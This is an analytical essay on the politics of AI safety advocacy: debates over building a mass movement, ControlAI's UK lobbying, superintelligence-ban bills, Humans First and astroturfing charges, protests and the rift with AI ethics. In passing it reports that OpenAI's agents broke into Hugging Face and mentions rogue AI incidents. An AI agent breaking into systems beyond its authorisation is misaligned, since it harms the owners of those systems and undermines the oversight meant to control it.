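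Transformer doesn't give the question wording or sample sizes, so readers can't judge how reliable these results are. A ranking also doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone whose daughter can't find work might rank extinction last and still see it as a real risk, as most Americans in Politico's poll do. The Seismic result helps McCoy's case only if people who worry mostly about jobs would also support rules to prevent extinction, which a ranking can't show.

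The article also describes people missing from the field, including graduates who can't find jobs, women humiliated by sexual deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. In the Seismic poll, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs. McCoy wants to put the people AI harms most at the centre of the movement because he expects them to fight hardest. Transformer concedes that there are no figures showing that a more diverse movement would find it easier to get laws passed.

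### Leicht's objections and his alternative

Leicht had published his case against a mass movement seven months earlier. His first objection is that nobody yet knows which AI safety laws will still be useful in a few years. Suppose campaigners had built a movement around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around regulating every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leicht thinks both demands would be unworkable now, because AI has changed so much. A small group of experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a popular movement may see the change as a betrayal.

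Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety has no similar measure. If a law lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, people can't see the difference, so a movement's leaders would struggle to convince members that a new demand was better than the old one.

Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. People would join out of hostility to big companies, worry about the environment or fear of discrimination, and they would reasonably want the movement to act on those concerns. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about extreme risks.

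His third objection, the one he applied to the moratorium fight, is about astroturfing. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists treats them as a sign of what many other voters think, but they are a much weaker sign if donors recruited them. Leicht fears that politicians would then also dismiss other public support for AI rules, including support that existed before anyone organised it.

Finally, he thinks protesters' mistakes would hurt experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so an ugly protest could become the main thing they associate with the field, and opponents could point to shared donors to link the experts to the protesters.

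Leicht would prefer separate groups that each speak for a narrow constituency, such as workers or artists. He holds up Encode as an example to follow, since it combined its appeal to young people with work on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Members of such groups have their own reasons to care, and one group's mistakes are less likely to damage the others.

Encode's later history suggests that this protection is limited. OpenAI subpoenaed it during the fight over SB 53, and in 2026 critics of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* traced Encode's support to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A group funded by its members' dues, as a union is, would be harder to dismiss than a narrow group funded by grants.

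McCoy described Leicht's attitude as typical of the AI safety community's "anti-politics". He said Congress will deal with AI sooner or later, and whichever groups are organised by then will shape the law. But Leicht also wants workers and artists to be organised. They disagree mainly about whether AI safety groups should try to build their own movement that includes these constituencies, or leave each one separate.

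### ControlAI and plain speech in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how ControlAI raised the subject directly with British politicians. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, said that many AI policy experts had warned him that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some had told him to talk about current issues instead. He concluded that they had misunderstood the problem, because most politicians had never heard of these ideas and so hadn't rejected them.

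ControlAI cold-emailed politicians and briefed those who responded. By February 2026, after little more than a year, it had briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. That is a success rate of up to 75%, although politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

The statement they supported was also fairly mild. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction and warns that superintelligence would compromise national security, but its only demand is "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had promised almost exactly that before it won the 2024 election, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) noted, so supporters were asking the government to keep a promise.

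Not everyone on ControlAI's list of politicians can vote in the UK Parliament. One version has 120 names: 44 members of the House of Commons, 44 members of the House of Lords, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The 44 MPs make up about 7% of the Commons.

Even so, the experts Alfour describes seem to have been wrong. Former ministers from both main parties, including a Conservative who had been minister for AI, signed a text about extinction. They can't have been reacting to the rogue AI incidents of summer 2026, because ControlAI had its 112 supporters by February.

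Alfour's broader claim, that the safety community discouraged plain speech, rests mostly on his own recollection. The Center for AI Policy had spoken openly to Congress about extinction since 2023, so this discouragement was not universal. His results also support honest lobbying more than a mass movement. ControlAI advertised to the public, but it won over politicians in private briefings, a common insider strategy, though its message was unusually blunt.

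By autumn ControlAI was asking for much more. It drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, and three days later over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and bills from backbench MPs rarely become law anyway.

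According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, just over ten MPs supported a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP on ControlAI's list, was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). The campaign had not produced a law. Burnham had said that Britain was well placed to broker international cooperation, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

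### The superintelligence statement and the bills that followed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

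Large organisations as well as famous people signed a second text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A teachers' union can contact members and lobby legislators, which a celebrity usually can't do. But signing a declaration takes very little effort, and SAG-AFTRA's late support for SB 1047 had not saved that bill.

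Demands for a ban soon reached both legislatures (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek one. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also wanted to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

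Sanders's path to this bill counts against Leicht's prediction that popular causes would displace extinction. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, at MIRI's offices. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting all new AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. Electricity prices were one of their main concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill to ban superintelligence came six months later, so he took up the less familiar cause even after campaigning on the popular one. He also blamed both dangers on the same people, which is close to McCoy's argument. His Senate office quoted him as refusing to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

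But Sanders is only one senator, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's House office, also linked the AI Kill Switch Act to that incident. Campaigners may have prepared politicians to respond, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the incident.

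People could agree on banning superintelligence but want very different laws, because the term is hard to define. That makes it harder for a ban to serve as the simple, lasting demand that Leicht thinks AI safety lacks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The American ban might therefore cover products already on sale. ControlAI's amendment used a narrower definition, under which a system must be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

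### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Humans First was a more direct test of Leicht's warnings, because AI safety insiders created it to organise the public. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the idea to talks in 2025 between Joe Allen, a writer who had worked on Bannon's show, and leaders of the Center for AI Safety. Two people from the centre incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the centre lent it money. The group launched in March with McCoy organising the left and Amy Kremer organising the right. Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

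The joint arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group chaired by Kremer. Allen left over the split, and McCoy, who had been helping to turn the left-wing side into a separate organisation, left later.

Kremer said that the left and right worked too differently to share a group, though she told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that it was "a great idea" in theory. But Transformer reported that accusations of astroturfing seemed to have played a significant role. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, for instance, called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, and pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Trump listened to some of the group's critics, including David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen.

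If Transformer is right, this is one of the clearest cases of a coalition losing members because of the belief that a small network was in control. Messages between the leaders from April would help show whether the accusations or the political differences mattered more.

The accusations did not keep conservatives away. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release, a stronger demand than anything in SB 53. Kremer said the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. But by August it had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. Publishing the amount would have been an easy way to reduce suspicion.

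People at one local protest cared much less about the money. In July more than 30 people demonstrated against a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name. Before the protest, some progressives had emailed a local organiser with worries about the group's conservative politics. Spitfire News also criticised Humans First from the left, for working with politicians such as Marsha Blackburn, whose online safety bill it saw as a threat to LGBTQ children's access to information. These critics objected to who else was in the coalition, so new donors would not have satisfied them.

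Leicht's prediction about popular causes fits Humans First better than Sanders. By September the group was running an "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour through states with close midterm races (Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). Kremer was still lobbying Congress on AI safety more generally. But a movement that blocks a data centre in New Jersey may only move it to another state, and neighbours who have blocked one have less reason to keep campaigning for tests of AI models.

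Humans in Control, a newer group, is trying to keep the concerns together by campaigning on jobs, scams and child safety as well as for an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, has been its director since August. The group hopes to influence the 2028 presidential primaries. According to its announcement, it accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, but not from founders or top executives. METR refuses donations from either. Humans in Control acknowledges that it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay and lead teams without close help from staff.

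### Protests and radical flanks

Protests about extinction risk have not drawn large crowds. The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. One of its demands was that AI companies' chief executives commit to a pause if everybody else did. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, had said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The low turnout supports McCoy's view that a movement needs issues besides extinction, but one march is weak evidence because many causes start small.

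Small protest groups can still be useful in other ways. The MP who opened a parliamentary debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Leicht's fear that experts would suffer for activists' behaviour has some support too. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public outreach. They parted ways just over two weeks later, after recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

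In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI, which bars members from illegal activity, condemned the attack. Transformer argued that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and noted that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence one might expect. One arrest isn't enough to show whether talk of extinction makes attacks more likely, but opponents can cite it even against groups that forbid violence.

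Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its "radical flank". It can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making their demands look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gives Insulate Britain as an example. Its members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue and so helping moderate groups win policy changes.

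That conclusion is uncertain because gas prices rose sharply in Britain around the same time, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. The example may also not apply well to AI. Leicht points out that moderates seem to benefit when the public can tell them apart from radicals, but AI safety groups often share funders and speakers. Soares, for example, leads a research institute and spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest.

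Other movements offer mixed lessons. Rogers thinks climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on the goal of slowing and reversing warming. They can also measure temperatures, which answers one of Leicht's objections in a way AI safety groups can't. But climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, an outcome PauseAI's American organisers want to avoid "at all costs". Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, finds hope in the campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took 20 years to ban the slave trade and about 30 more to end slavery, which is longer than people who expect superintelligence within a decade think they have.

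### The split with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers would connect a movement to civil rights groups and unions, but many of them see existential risk as a distraction. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the feuding rebel groups in a Monty Python film. Häggström (2024), who quotes him, thinks the joke is exaggerated but contains more truth than one might wish.

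Part of the dispute is over who gets heard. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that how a field's boundaries are drawn affects which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts.

Müller and Spielkamp detail the ethics side's objections in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They say that talk of superintelligence makes it sound inevitable, so people argue about how to control it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. They also object to longtermist arithmetic, in which a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as an expected loss of ten billion, more than everyone alive today. Once someone accepts that calculation, no present injustice can compete with it. Müller and Spielkamp think this makes real dialogue impossible, because one side's method is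 designed to override the other's concerns.

This is a serious objection to longtermism, but many people worry about AI without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive now is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would matter a great deal even to someone who gave future generations no extra weight. The case in ControlAI's statement is based on national security and doesn't mention the distant future.

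Müller and Spielkamp add that fear of superintelligence suits AI companies, because it doesn't threaten their current business. Grants for alignment research may not threaten that business, but a ban or a pause on advanced AI would threaten the companies directly. Campaigners for a ban, like AlgorithmWatch, reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable.

The two sides already share some allies and demands. The political arms of Economic Security California and the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. According to the AI Now Institute, Economic Security California also belongs to a coalition with Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two well-known critics of the industry. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now heads the Signal Foundation, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both sides could support outside audits,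 reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

But they find it easier to block something together than to agree on a law. After the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era* that agreeing on "what we don't want" was the easy part.

An alliance would require concessions from both AlgorithmWatch and safety groups. AlgorithmWatch already accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, and it is willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods if they leave room for rights and justice. It would probably also have to accept rules for dangers nobody has yet observed, such as a power to stop the release of a model that fails a safety test. Safety groups would have to stop ranking discrimination or job losses below extinction whenever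 these issues compete for space in a bill.

That may be hard, because much of the case for a mass movement treats present harms as a way to win support for something else. Transformer describes them as a possible "gateway" to existential risk, and Sherman talks of taking "side roads" to reach his destination. An ethics researcher could reasonably conclude that allies who think this way would leave once they got what they wanted.

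The ethics side also can't supply a mass movement by itself. Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California. Bracy says in *The Critics are Right* that the left has made progress on policy but failed to take its case to the public. An alliance would give safety groups access to more organisations, but someone would still have to recruit the public.

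Politicians can split a coalition by satisfying one partner, as Newsom did with the actors, so a written agreement might help more than a shared philosophy. Before negotiations begin, safety and ethics groups could promise to oppose any bill that protects one side's main concern by giving up the other's. The FRONTIER Act would test that promise because it spares state laws on children but not all those on catastrophic risk.
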